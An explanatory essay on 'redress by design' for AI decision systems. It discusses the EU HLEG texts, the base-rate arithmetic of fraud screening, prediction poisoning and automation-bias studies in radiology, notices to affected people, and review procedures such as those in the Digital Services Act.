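# Redress by design: building contestability and remedy into AI systems

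## What redress by design means and where it came from

Redress by design is the principle that an organisation building an AI system to make decisions about people should also build in, from the start, ways to find wrong decisions, let people contest them, and put them right. The phrase dates from European policy work of 2019 and 2020 around the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018 as an independent adviser on AI ethics and policy. It is modelled on "privacy by design", the rule that engineers should build protection of personal data into a system instead of adding it afterwards.

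The organisation that develops an AI system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions is its deployer. An affected person is anyone those decisions are about. Affected people often never use the system. When a benefits office checks claimants for fraud with a program it has bought, its staff are the users, and the claimants may not know the program exists.

### Contestability, remedy and redress

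Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and get someone to reconsider it. A remedy is whatever puts the wrong right, such as a new decision, a corrected record, compensation, or a change that stops the system from repeating the error. Redress is the whole process from objection to remedy.

Contestability and remedy don't always occur together. A claimant might win an appeal against a fraud finding and get the payments back, but still have only part of a remedy because a second agency has an uncorrected copy of the finding on file. A deployer can also discover a fault on its own and repay everyone who lost money before anyone objects.

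Writers on AI use the words more loosely. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, describe redress as a way for individuals both to challenge and to rectify the adverse effects of AI systems, treating contestability as part of redress. They object that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm, when it also has to provide for the harm that happens anyway.

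Contestability and remedy both predate AI. *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues, 2022) points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already promises an effective remedy before a tribunal and a right to rectify one's personal data, and that EU consumer law has its own tradition of individual redress. The paper adds that citizens can hardly exercise these rights against AI systems, because the systems often provide no means of doing so. The main thing redress by design adds to these older rights is that somebody has to plan the route to a remedy before the system makes its first decision.

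### The HLEG's texts and the origin of the phrase

The HLEG published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability. Human agency includes a form of contestability. In a passage quoted by Fanni and colleagues, the group wrote that users should, "where possible", be able to assess or challenge the system for themselves. This promise is modest because it doesn't apply where a challenge is impracticable, and because "users", read strictly, excludes a benefits claimant whose case someone else runs through the program. Fanni and colleagues also object that the group never explained how to put human agency and oversight into practice.

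The AI HLEG next addressed governments in its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on 26 June 2019. The recommendations called on policymakers to take 33 actions, according to *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Also on 26 June, the group began piloting the assessment list attached to its guidelines, and more than 350 stakeholders took part. The group published the revised list, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), on 17 July 2020 as a checklist and a web tool that developers and deployers can use to assess their own systems against the seven requirements.

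Redress by design naturally ended up in the checklist, because the checklist reaches people who are still making design choices. The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that the organisation answering the questions would also have to pay for the redress, while the affected person has no part in the exercise.

In 2020, between the guidelines and the checklist, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI. The Commission warned that people harmed by an AI system may lack the evidence they need to bring a court case, and may have weaker redress than if a traditional technology had caused the harm. But Fanni and colleagues found that the White Paper offered no concrete way for users to get a faulty decision corrected.

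In an Italian article, Quintarelli, Corea and colleagues (2019) proposed "redress by design", using the English phrase, as a principle for AI systems whose decisions can affect people's lives. The article, *Una prospettiva etica sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("An ethical perspective on Artificial Intelligence"), appeared in the third issue of *BioLaw Journal* for 2019. An undated online version contains the same phrase in a nearly identical passage.

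It is therefore uncertain who coined the phrase. The online version lists the HLEG's 2019 guidelines among the works its authors took into particular account, so they presumably finished it after April of that year. The HLEG's June recommendations date from the same period. The authors state that they wrote in full autonomy and that the views are theirs alone, but that doesn't settle where the phrase came from. It is safer to credit them with the fullest early argument for the principle than with coining its name.

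### Wrong answers from a system that works

The same five authors published an English version of the argument three years later, *A principle-based approach to AI* (Corea, Fossa and colleagues, 2022). They keep the Italian text's passage on redress nearly sentence for sentence. They add a link to Article 111 of the Italian Constitution, which they read as granting access to justice, and to the right to a fair trial where automated decisions enter court proceedings.

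The argument for redress by design starts from the claim that even a fully functioning AI system with no defects will make some incorrect predictions. Corea and colleagues say this is because the training data may contain bias and because the system is a statistical engine whose results are necessarily probabilistic. Finding and repairing faults, the ordinary response to a bad product, will therefore not remove every wrong decision.

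Corea and colleagues then compare the AI system with a speed camera. A driver caught speeding is fined and can appeal, but the law in effect treats the driver as guilty until proven innocent. They accept this for the camera because it is deterministic and, if properly configured, certified and controlled, establishes that the car was going too fast. If a statistical system that is right 98% of the time replaced the camera and the presumption of guilt stayed the same, the other 2% of cases would involve treating an innocent person as guilty or denying someone a service they are entitled to.

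The harm may also extend beyond the decision. The authors mention social blame and hostile comments online, which can spread until nobody can remove them. An appeal is a poor defence against all this. They note that an appeal procedure may not exist, or may be ineffective, too expensive, too slow or out of reach for some people, and that even a successful appeal may not undo the knock-on harm.

Under redress by design, designers should provide in advance for redundancy, alternative systems, alternative procedures, an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints) or something similar. These arrangements should make it possible to identify, verify and correct a working system's wrong decisions and, eventually, to improve its predictions.

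This argument relies too heavily on the word "deterministic". Many trained classifiers are deterministic, in that the same input always produces the same output, and they still get people wrong. The camera differs from a fraud classifier because it measures speed, which is what the law limits, while the classifier infers fraud from features that tend to accompany it, such as a pattern of earnings or a change of address. Some honest people have those features. The comparison still holds as one between measuring and inferring, and it then also covers simple scoring rules that involve no machine learning.

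The appeal to bias is similarly loose. A system trained on biased data is arguably defective, in which case its errors are no evidence about systems without defects. The argument doesn't need to appeal to bias, since inference from imperfect signs can produce wrong answers without it. But a provider should not be able to count a correctable bias among the errors that every working system makes. Corea and colleagues come close to inviting this when they say that it would be inappropriate to class the 2% as "mistakes", and that tolerating them keeps the algorithm flexible and able to adapt. A fixed model with a 2% error rate doesn't adapt unless somebody retrains it.

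They give a better reason for tolerating some error in a later passage on governance. A driving-assistance system may cause some accidents, even fatal ones, while greatly reducing the total number, and they compare this with how societies treat medicines. They want democratic processes to set the acceptable level of error, and they suggest an agency that would monitor AI and could impose fines. This makes the case for redress considerably stronger. If a society accepts a known rate of wrong decisions for the overall benefit, those decisions harm particular people who had no say in the matter, and these people should at least have a working way to get the decisions corrected.

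Scale makes the matter more pressing. Quintarelli and colleagues observe that people comparing mugshots by eye could cover a few tens of thousands of individuals. AI can cover many millions. Constitution drafters could rely on human slowness to limit such powers without writing the limit down. Appeals are similar, since an office with enough staff to hear complaints about the decisions of a few dozen officials may be overwhelmed by complaints about an automated system.

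The 2019 article also works through a case that the later paper's passage on redress leaves out. New copyright rules were about to push video platforms to filter uploads with software that compares each video against a database of protected material. Because the penalties were high, the authors expected platforms to tune the filters to catch as many infringements as possible, even though this would block more lawful videos. The loss might look marginal across society, but it is a complete violation of a right for the person whose lawful video is blocked. Appeals would go to a national authority such as AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, and the authors predicted that many people would find the procedure too slow or too complicated.

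Their design avoids the need for an appeal. When the filter predicts an infringement, the uploader can still publish the video at once by attaching a verified identity to it, much as some public Wi-Fi networks verify people by text message. The uploader takes responsibility for the video, and if a rights holder objects, an ordinary court decides with the usual safeguards. This meets their definition of an alternative procedure, and it saves a wrongly blocked uploader the time that a complaints desk would take. But the uploader gives up anonymity, and a critic of a powerful company may prefer a blocked video to a traceable one. The design also suits only decisions that can safely be suspended. A bank that pays out a doubtful loan, for example, may never recover the money.

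### What 98% accuracy means for the people flagged

Corea and colleagues invented their figures of 98% and 2% for the sake of argument, and the figures understate the difficulty. In another invented example, a benefits office screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have committed fraud. Its system is right about 98% of the guilty and 98% of the innocent. It flags 98 of the 100 guilty people, but also 198 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Those 198 are false positives, cases the system flags even though the person lacks the feature it looks for.

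The office now has 296 names on its list, and 198 of them, about two thirds, belong to innocent people. The system was 98% accurate, as promised, because it was wrong about 200 of the 10,000 people screened, including two guilty people it missed. But that figure covers everyone screened. What matters to a person on the list is the chance that someone listed is guilty, which is about 33%.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If *p* is the share of people who commit fraud and *a* is the share of cases the system gets right in each group, the innocent share of the list is (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) divided by the sum of (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) and *ap*. With *a* at 98%, the list looks like this:

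| Fraudsters among 10,000 people | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 180 | 16% |
| 200 | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 100 | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 95% |

When the fraud rate and the error rate are both 2%, a flagged person is as likely to be innocent as guilty. When fraud is rarer than error, most of the people flagged are innocent. Screening programmes often look for rare things, so this is not unusual.

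The arithmetic weakens the speed camera's presumption of guilt more than the paper's numbers suggest. In the example with 100 fraudsters, presuming that a flagged person is guilty is wrong two times out of three. An official who answers an objection by saying that the system is 98% accurate has misunderstood the figure. If everyone wrongly flagged came forward, the deployer should prepare for 198 well-founded objections for every 10,000 people screened, or nearly 20,000 for every million.

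To see how "redundancy" could help, suppose the office puts its 296 names through a second, equally accurate check whose errors are unrelated to the first check's. The second check would confirm about 96 of the guilty and only about 4 of the innocent, so the innocent share of the list would fall from two thirds to roughly 4%, though the office would miss two more guilty people. This improvement depends on the errors being unrelated. A second model trained on the same records will tend to flag the same innocent people, and in the worst case it confirms all 198. A human reviewer who sees the first result before looking at the file may do no better.

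### Active human agency

Fanni, Steinkogler, Zampedri and Pierson approached redress from a different field, media and communication studies. Their paper developed from one presented at a conference in 2020. The journal *AI & Society* accepted it on 13 April 2022, the same day as the paper by Corea and colleagues, and printed it in 2023. They write mainly about power and only a little about the error rate of AI systems.

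They begin with the media scholar Nicholas Garnham and the example of a radio. The owner of a broken radio could complain to the manufacturer and receive a replacement or its value. The authors argue that people who deal with AI systems mostly have no such recourse, a condition they call "passive human agency." In the opposite condition, which they call "active human agency," people can intervene and contest faulty or harmful outcomes. Contestability and redress are the means of achieving it.

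Fanni and colleagues define AI contestability and redress together, as "an easily accessible and meaningful process" that includes tools or mechanisms "by design" and enables users or affected entities to contest an AI-enabled decision swiftly. This definition is close in spirit to redress by design, and they repeat that designers should embed such mechanisms in AI systems. But it covers only contesting a decision, not what the person gets after winning. Fanni and colleagues fill part of this gap by borrowing a distinction between restorative redress, which makes the injured party whole again, and retributive redress, which punishes the offender.

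Fanni and colleagues' main example is a healthcare chatbot that the software company Nabla tested on mock patients, in an experiment never meant for production use. The chatbot advised a patient who was struggling to breathe to do some stretching. When another asked whether to commit suicide, it said yes. It suggested that a third, who reported feeling sad, take a walk, see a friend or recycle old electronics. Nabla concluded that the software was unfit for dealing with patients. Fanni and colleagues take the episode to show that such advice puts patients at risk and that they have little means to contest or correct it.

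The example is alarming, but it fits the proposal badly because a chatbot's bad advice is not a decision that anyone can appeal. There is no refusal to overturn or file to correct, and reviewing dangerous advice doesn't help a patient who has already followed it. Testing before release (which Nabla did), a warning, or a quick way to reach a human would have helped. An injured patient might also receive compensation. If the chatbot had instead decided who gets an appointment, a patient who was denied one could contest the refusal.

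Fanni and colleagues argue that ethical guidance alone cannot protect fundamental rights, and they want AI legislation to give people an enforceable right to contest or rectify an AI-enabled decision. At a minimum, they ask for an effective complaints procedure with remedies, backed by bodies that audit whether organisations follow their own redress policies and that offer a contact point to anyone who believes a system has infringed their rights. Legislators would first have to define which decisions people can contest, who may contest them, who is accountable for them and how the review should proceed. People may also not use the right once they have it. Fanni and colleagues cite consumer research in which dissatisfied customers decided whether to seek redress partly by how likely they thought they were to succeed.

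The two versions differ in who has to act. Corea and colleagues want to correct the errors of a working system, and much of what they propose, such as a second check, could clear the 198 innocent people in the screening example before any of them complains. Fanni and colleagues want to give people power over the system. That power does nothing until someone uses it, but it also covers cases in which the system has made no error. Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects an applicant for having moved house four times in three years. She did move four times, and the landlord does want to exclude such people, so there is no predictive error to correct. She may still have a good objection to the rule, but only a right to contest the decision gives her a way to raise it.

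## Detecting wrong decisions and telling people they can object

Before anyone can correct a wrong decision, the organisation or the affected person has to notice it. This is hard for both, because staff who check an AI system's answers tend to gradually start agreeing with them, and affected people often don't know that an AI system was involved.

### Prediction poisoning

Quintarelli (2019), in the November blog post *Reinforcing human centrality in AI through Prediction Poisoning*, proposed a way for an organisation to catch errors itself. The post starts from the argument that even a sound system makes mistakes, and applies that argument to a doctor who uses a diagnostic machine.

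When a machine's answer differs from the doctor's, Quintarelli expects the doctor to go along with the machine, because agreeing is safer for the doctor. A doctor who overrules a correct answer will have to explain why if the patient gets worse, but one who accepts a wrong answer can say the symptoms didn't seem strong enough to contradict it.

The proposed cure is to reverse some of the machine's answers before the doctor sees them. The system keeps a record of the reversals, and the doctor knows that they happen but not where. A doctor who can't trust the screen has to form an independent judgement. There are four possible cases:

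| Answer on the screen | Doctor's response to the screen | Doctor and the machine's real answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Agrees | Same | The diagnosis stands |
| Real | Disagrees | Different | Third opinion |
| Reversed | Disagrees | Same | The doctor's diagnosis stands |
| Reversed | Agrees | Different | Third opinion |

A third opinion is sought if, and only if, the doctor's diagnosis differs from the machine's actual one. The reversal changes only what the doctor sees. This works for yes-or-no questions, but with five possible diseases, a doctor who rejects a false answer hasn't necessarily agreed with the true one. The third opinion can come from another doctor or from a second machine with a different algorithm and training, whose answers are not reversed.

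A machine that is wrong in 5% of cases would err on 50 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor who is wrong in 10% would err on 100. If their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong about 5 patients. Only the machine would be wrong in 45 cases and only the doctor in 95, so they would disagree on 140 cases, which go to a third opinion. The 5 shared errors go unnoticed because the two answers match. If the doctor always defers to the machine and the system reverses nothing, all 50 machine errors pass. A third reader who is also wrong in 10% of cases would get 14 of the 140 wrong, which makes 19 errors in all, including the 5 shared ones.

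The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes human and AI errors as only partially overlapping, which is encouraging but does not make them independent. If the doctor shared half of the machine's 50 errors, 25 would go undetected. Only 100 cases would go to a third opinion, and a hospital might mistake this drop in disagreements for progress.

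Quintarelli doesn't say how many answers to reverse. If 5% are reversed, the screen is still right about 90% of the time, as often as the doctor is, so the doctor will still be tempted to defer to it, but if 50% are reversed, the screen is no better than a coin toss and the doctor might as well work without it. A doctor who defers anyway will at least show up in the record, since every reversed answer the doctor accepts leads to a third opinion.

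### Do doctors defer?

Quintarelli argues from incentives and remarks that lab technicians already confirm the tendency, but offers no experiment. Later research supports much of this account of the problem.

An experiment with mock jurors comes close to testing the incentive. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist fared better when the AI had missed the bleed too. Half of jurors sided with the patient in that version, compared with nearly three quarters when the AI had found the bleed and about 56% when the story involved no AI.

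Quintarelli also doubted that legal recognition of the machine's fallibility would make doctors look harder. The jury experiment gives his doubt some support. When both doctor and AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Giving jurors that error rate therefore makes it easier to defend a doctor who deferred to a mistaken all-clear. But Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says that people who know AI makes errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

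Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. It can be very large in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

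Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested something closer to prediction poisoning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category on a mammography rating scale. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own assessment. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved that rate. The experiment involved six radiologists at one centre and an unrealistically high error rate, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary screening.

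AI errors that researchers did not plant also mislead people. In *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. Readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They did better with the AI on healthy scans that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. A false alarm gives the reader something to inspect and dismiss, whereas the AI marks nothing when it misses a cancer.

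Training may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. The advice was optional, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

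These experiments make the worry about deference credible, but none of them tests Quintarelli's remedy, which depends on doctors knowing that the system reverses some answers.

### Objections, and a more honest alternative

In Quintarelli's design, doctors know in advance that some answers are false, much as participants in a blinded trial know that some of the pills are placebos. This is Quintarelli's answer to the objection that lying to clinicians sounds indefensible in a hospital. It works better for doctors than for patients, who also have an interest in knowing that their hospital plants false diagnoses.

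A third opinion reduces the danger to patients. Suppose the machine correctly detects a tumour, but the screen shows an all-clear and the doctor believes it. The doctor's diagnosis then differs from the machine's actual result, so the patient gets a third opinion. But the patient in Quintarelli's example has a serious acute illness and may be unable to wait for one.

Another risk is that measures against automation bias can make people suspicious enough to discount correct output, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns. Prediction poisoning encourages this. If the system reverses one answer in ten, about 5 of the machine's 50 errors will appear on the screen as correct answers. A doctor who rejects one of them out of suspicion unknowingly confirms the machine's mistake, and nobody will look again. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management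 in Sepsis* recommends using planted errors to train clinicians in simulation, which is safer.

On cost, Quintarelli answers that doctors can work faster because they know the system will check them. But if working faster raised the doctor's error rate from 10% to 15%, third opinions would rise from 140 to 185 and shared errors from 5 to between 7 and 8. Quintarelli also suggests that, before anyone seeks a third opinion, the doctor and patient could discuss the drawbacks of following or ignoring the machine and any reasons the doctor has for thinking it wrong, and then the patient could decide. This saves money partly by leaving a hard medical judgement to the patient, who is the least equipped to make it.

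A hospital can get the same 140 referrals without deceiving anyone if the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer and the system then compares the two. The system has to use this first diagnosis rather than a later revision. When Pesapane and colleagues showed the altered advice only after a first reading, radiologists still changed a correct assessment to match it in 33.9% of cases.

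Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may also weaken a radiologist's incentive to defer to the AI. In an experiment with 282 mock jurors, a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nobody yet knows whether reading twice protects a doctor when the AI also misses the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026).

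The AI also has to work independently, because it is a poor check on a person's answer if it has already seen that answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), openly gave 70 doctors an AI's opinion either before or after their own. Doctors scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. But when the doctor went first, the AI could see the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent analysis then contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

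Kempt and Nagel would call in another doctor only when an AI second opinion diverges significantly from the first doctor's view, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even when the two agree. *AI and XAI second opinion* traces their dispute to "false confirmation", where the AI's answer matches a doctor's mistaken one. In the example, this happens in 5 of the 860 cases where the answers match. A second doctor looking for these errors would have to read all 860 cases, or 172 for each error. That might be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but unreasonable for a sprained ankle.

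Some disagreements have no single correct answer that a third reader could find. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the doctor prefers close monitoring, and the medical evidence is mixed. Both may be partly right. Another opinion may help, but a majority vote won't settle which risk this patient should take.

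As machines improve, each third opinion will also be less likely to catch a machine error. If the machine's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, 108 of the 1,000 cases would still go to a third opinion, but only 9 would involve a machine error. The hospital would need 12 third opinions to catch each one, up from about 3. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people are less prepared to step in when a more capable system fails. The paper treats the quality of oversight as something to measure, which a hospital could do if it records first diagnoses.

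Patients could start a check of an AI diagnosis themselves by asking for a second opinion. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should have a right to an independent opinion, possibly from another AI system, and that the health care system should be the main provider. Ploug and Holm leave open exactly when it should pay. Patients can now get second opinions only on treatment that isn't urgent. This may exclude the emergency patients who need them most, because time pressure makes automation bias more likely.

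### Four steps for the affected person

A patient usually knows there is a diagnosis to question, but other affected people may not know that anything has happened. Pi and Proctor divide the search for redress into four steps, which people may take out of order: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence, and responding to the outcome.

People can object only if they know that a system exists and that it has harmed them. In February 2017, the city of Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm, software that forecasts crime to guide police work. The public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. Even an excellent complaints procedure would have been useless during those 20 months. Harm can also be hard to recognise from a single case. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that rejected more than 200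 qualified applicants because of their age, but each applicant saw only their own rejection.

The second step is confusing because the right place to complain might be the company, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Companies also have little incentive to make their own complaint channels easy to find. Pi and Proctor cite customers who alleged that the Apple Card gave women worse credit terms and said no appeal worked. In another case, a user publicly described a troubling exchange with an eating-disorder charity's chatbot. An executive at the charity accused the user of lying but later retracted the accusation.

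The third obstacle is a lack of evidence. Teachers in Houston suspected that software had rated them unfairly, but the developer treated the algorithm as a trade secret and refused to disclose how it worked. Responsibility may also be spread across the provider, the deployer and their suppliers, so an affected person can't tell who caused the error. Design can help with at least part of this. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping records of each version of a system, so that the same inputs will reproduce the decision when someone challenges it.

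Finally, the person has to judge whether the outcome is good enough and, if it isn't, find the energy to continue. Pi and Proctor quote the scholar Sara Ahmed on this stage: "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled."

### What a useful notice contains

Landau and colleagues, writing about government systems after a workshop with officials, companies and advocates, call for two kinds of notice. The public should hear about a system before an agency decides to adopt it, and each person should hear that automation played a part in their case. Individual notice isn't enough because a forecast that guides police work, as in Pittsburgh, may never produce a formal decision to notify anyone about.

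An individual notice should explain how the organisation reached the decision and what the person would have to present to contest it. Suppose a claimant's benefits stop because a program has attributed another woman's wages to her. A useful letter would tell her that a program flagged her claim and an officer confirmed the flag, that the reason was €900 in wages from a named bakery in March, and that the figure came from the tax agency. It would also say where to send proof that she never worked there, and by when. A letter that mentioned only "elevated risk indicators" would not tell her which facts to dispute.

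That letter deals with false data about one person. Landau and colleagues list other sources of error, which claimants need different information to detect. If the program misapplies a rule, the claimant needs to see the rule. If the officer misread the program's recommendation, the claimant needs to know both the recommendation and the officer's decision. If the system is probabilistic, it helps her to know what share of the people it flags turn out to be innocent. "98% accurate" would mislead her, as the screening example showed.

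Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, describe a similar list in French rules on administrative decisions. It covers how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, how it weighted the factors in the person's case, and what operations it performed. They caution that weights explain little when the inputs don't correspond to anything the person would recognise. Pi and Proctor add that too much detail can overwhelm people. They want researchers to test whether an explanation enables people to identify errors and challenge decisions, rather than whether people feel they understand it.

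### The burden on individuals

Edwards and Veale's main objection is that even a perfect notice leaves it to the recipient to act. People in Europe could already ask organisations for the personal data held on them, but Edwards and Veale write that mainly journalists and insiders used this right effectively, because it took so much time and persistence. They expect even fewer people to use a right to an explanation.

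An explanation may not help even the people who use it. Bias often shows up only across all the people a system has judged, so one person's file can look reasonable. The remedy may also arrive too late for that person. Edwards and Veale fear "an illusion of remedy" and compare it with online consent, where a click on an unread privacy policy protects the company more than the user. A right that hardly anyone can exercise may be worse than none if it leads legislators to think they have solved the problem.

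The people most likely to depend on a benefits decision are also among the least able to contest it. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes often can't afford a lawyer or take time away from work or caring for relatives, and that free legal services have very limited capacity.

Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but want more attention to system design and to checks before deployment, so that fewer people need a remedy. Landau and colleagues similarly recommend that agencies test a system's process for contesting decisions on real cases before launch, keep evaluating it afterwards, and track the number and kind of challenges. Many challenges may point to a flaw, but agencies can conclude very little from a low number, because various obstacles stop people from objecting.

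So the organisation should also examine decisions that nobody has contested. In the earlier screening example, the system flagged 296 people, of whom 198 were innocent. If the benefits office thoroughly investigated 30 of them at random, it could expect to find about 20 innocent people. That would be reason enough to stop acting on the list, even before any claimant complained. The sample wouldn't show which of the other 266 were innocent. The office would have to investigate those people too, or tell them the case against them and let them respond.

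## Reviewing an objection and putting the result right

If a benefits claimant objects, the office needs a procedure for reconsidering her case. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, identified the main choices in designing one by studying responses to an Australian government consultation. The consultation concerned eight voluntary principles for AI, proposed in 2019, which included contestability. Of the 116 published responses, 65 discussed appeals, remedies or related ideas. Most came from academics and businesses, and Lyons and colleagues caution that the people most exposed to automated decisions were poorly represented.

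### Choices to make before anyone objects

The deployer first has to decide what people can contest. The Australian draft let them challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Many respondents wanted to add its training data, its decision rules and its effects on whole groups. A narrow scope is easier to administer, because an officer can check facts such as whether €900 in wages belongs to a particular claimant. But it would not help the rental applicant whom a landlord's program rejected for moving house too often, because she objects to the rule itself.

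Some people lack the time or ability to object themselves, so respondents suggested class actions and complaints by representatives. Victoria's information commissioner also favoured letting people object if an algorithm might affect them in future.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. One group of academics proposed that this should be the people or institutions with the power to fix the problem or pay for it. In the benefits case this could mean several organisations, because the office can restore payments, the provider can change the program, and only the tax agency can correct its own wage records. It seems fairest for the claimant to deal only with the office, and for the office to pursue the others.

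The review may be internal, by the organisation that made the decision, or external, by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. An internal reviewer can reverse a decision quickly, though Adobe pointed out that small businesses may struggle to provide one.

Finally, people need to hear about the decision, how to object and what the review concluded. The responses were vague about this, and none described the route to a review. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes an example from Amsterdam, where camera cars photograph licence plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. The city realised only after launch that some circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, might justify an exemption. It then set up a website where drivers can see the photographs and object, and had inspectors check each apparent violation.

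### Human, machine or outside reviewer

Many of the Australian respondents insisted on human review. A person can consider circumstances that nobody thought to put in the data, and some writers see a hearing by another person as a matter of dignity. But respondents also mentioned fatigue, complacency, bias and the difficulty of keeping up with many objections. National Australia Bank worried that decisions remade by humans might not be reproducible.

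Human review can also make decisions worse. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* cites research going back to 1954 in which adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tended to produce more mistakes. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) ran an online experiment and found that keeping a human involved made people more willing to use algorithmic recommendations but reduced accuracy.

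An appeal is different when it brings in new evidence. A letter from the bakery stating that it never employed the claimant is a new fact rather than a rival prediction, and a reviewer needs no special judgement to see its importance. Human involvement also doesn't always make decisions worse. Michigan's MiDAS system tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those tags were false. According to Psyche, about 44% of fraud findings were false when people worked with the system. That rate is still terrible, and the human and automated cases may have differed, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the machine alone.

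Lyons and colleagues also ask what a human reviewer would do. The reviewer might check the input data, examine how the program works or make a new decision, with or without seeing the original one. A reviewer who only confirms that the program produced the stated score will uphold nearly every decision.

Software can do some reviewing too. Lyons and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Marco Almada to have a trusted third party's algorithm review decisions. The algorithm could check whether a decision followed the rules without exposing the provider's trade secrets. It would be quick and consistent, but it would repeat the error if it used the same false wage record. It also could not judge whether the rules were fair.

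Review may also change the decisions that come before it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studies tennis, where the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye can correct officials' line calls. Its central result is that selective review by the machine is associated with differences in the officials' initial calls. Accurate review can shift errors from one type to another. Benefits officers might similarly confirm more doubtful flags if they expect appeals to catch the mistakes. If few people appeal, most of those mistakes would go uncorrected.

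An outside body has no earlier decision of its own to defend. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite older research that found people thought an appeal was fairer when someone new decided it. They also warn that relying on the courts to review automated decisions would overwhelm the courts. An organisation can limit the load by reviewing objections itself first and sending only unresolved disputes outside.

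The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove posts or suspend accounts, and to accept free electronic complaints for at least six months. Platforms may use software to handle complaints, but they can't decide them by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the system can catch cases that moderation missed. The smallest companies are exempt.

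A user can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. But the body can't impose a binding settlement, so if the platform ignores its decision, the user may still have to go to court.

### Feeling fairly treated

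Most experiments on review processes measure whether people consider them fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about a bank that had refused a loan to Kim, a fictional applicant. Depending on the version, Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and add information for the same system to reassess, or could ask a different person to decide again on the original information. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence decisions, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

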